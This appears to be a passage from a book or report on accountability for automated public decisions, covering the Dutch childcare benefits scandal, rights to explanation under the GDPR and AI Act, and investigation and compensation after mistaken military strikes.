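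Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. About 69,000 parents had applied to be recognised as victims by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000, each entitled to at least €30,000. Statistics Netherlands initially counted 1,115 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2020. It later compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made children more likely to be placed in care. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

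Parents objected, but for years it seldom helped. They could not tell what to dispute, because letters asked for more evidence without stating what was missing. The tax authority missed its legal deadlines, sometimes by more than a year, while the payments remained stopped. It also left relevant documents out of files it sent to the courts. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents in the agency case. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020.

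In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. People had reviewed decisions at nearly every stage, through an official, an objection procedure and two levels of court. This review failed because reviewers worked from incomplete files and applied the same harsh rule. An appeal needs a reviewer who can see evidence the first decision-maker ignored and is able and willing to question the rule as well as its application.

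### Rights to an explanation

To challenge a decision, people need to know how an authority reached it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in February 2025 in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her too little information to understand it.

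The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A formula or a detailed description of every computing step is not enough, because neither would be intelligible. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

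In the Netherlands, a parent who learned from such an explanation that her score would have been lower if she were Dutch would have had a discrimination case. But officials made the final decisions themselves, so the tax authority could have argued that the decisions were not solely automated. The court's earlier SCHUFA ruling makes this defence harder if officials rely heavily on a score.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law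 doesn't already provide such a right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

The date when the right takes effect is uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and this year's amending law appears to keep that date. But the amending law postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, so until December 2027 an office might argue that it has no high-risk systems.

Neither right includes an appeal on the merits or continued benefits during an appeal. In example B, the explanation should therefore come with the decision, without the claimant having to request it. A useful letter would list the income that the claimant and the employer each reported for each month, state which months differ, and show how the caseworker calculated the debt. It would also say that the file would not have been flagged if the March figures had matched. The office should send the claimant the whole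 file on request and should not collect the debt until a caseworker who took no part in the finding has decided the objection.

A fair appeal process helps only the people who use it. Caseworkers who check properly still confirm 49 wrong flags a month. If one in five of these claimants objects and all who object win, about 10 people are cleared and 39 pay money they don't owe. The office should treat each successful objection as a sign of a possible fault in the system and search for everyone else in the same position, which the officials behind Robodebt failed to do for years.

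### When an appeal comes too late

People can't appeal a decision that has killed them, so the radio warning in example A is the pilot's only chance to respond. This is another reason to make sure he recognises that it is meant for him. After a mistaken killing, the state can only find out what happened, compensate the survivors and correct the system.

An investigation has to be independent of the unit that fired. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in and around a car that analysts had followed for hours, believing it carried a bomb. The Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists questioned its account. The US Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no breach of the law, and nobody was punished. Responsibility gaps can arise even when no machine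 learning is involved, and investigators who look only for someone to blame may have no explanation to give the relatives.

Under international rules, air-accident investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so people have less reason to hide mistakes from them. A separate inquiry can deal with negligence or crime. Investigators of an AI system can also rerun the stored version of the classifier on the recorded data, changing one input at a time to find out what would have altered the label. They need access to the model, and the state must secure that right in the purchase contract.

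Compensation should not depend on proving fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. That is plausible for blame, but only if somebody still has a duty to explain, pay and repair. Foreign victims of American attacks depend largely on goodwill, because the ordinary claims procedure excludes combat damage. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments, yet the Pentagon made none in 2020. The families of the Iranians killed by the Vincennes waited until 1996 for a settlement, in which the United States did not admit liability. It provided $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

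A state could instead set money aside before it fields a weapon. Suppose, as before, that fielding the base-defence system early adds a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner with 180 people aboard. At $300,000 per person, the expected compensation is $540,000, which the ministry could charge to the budget of the office that wants the system early. That office would then bear some of the cost of the risk it chose to accept. The sum is far too small to represent the value of the lives, so it must never replace the limits on firing.

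Other bases may be running the same classifier, so the ministry should withdraw that version everywhere without waiting for the final report. The classifier should stay out of use until investigators can explain the error and a repaired version has passed a new test. A named officer should then tell the relatives what the fault was, who had accepted the risk of such a fault, and what has changed.
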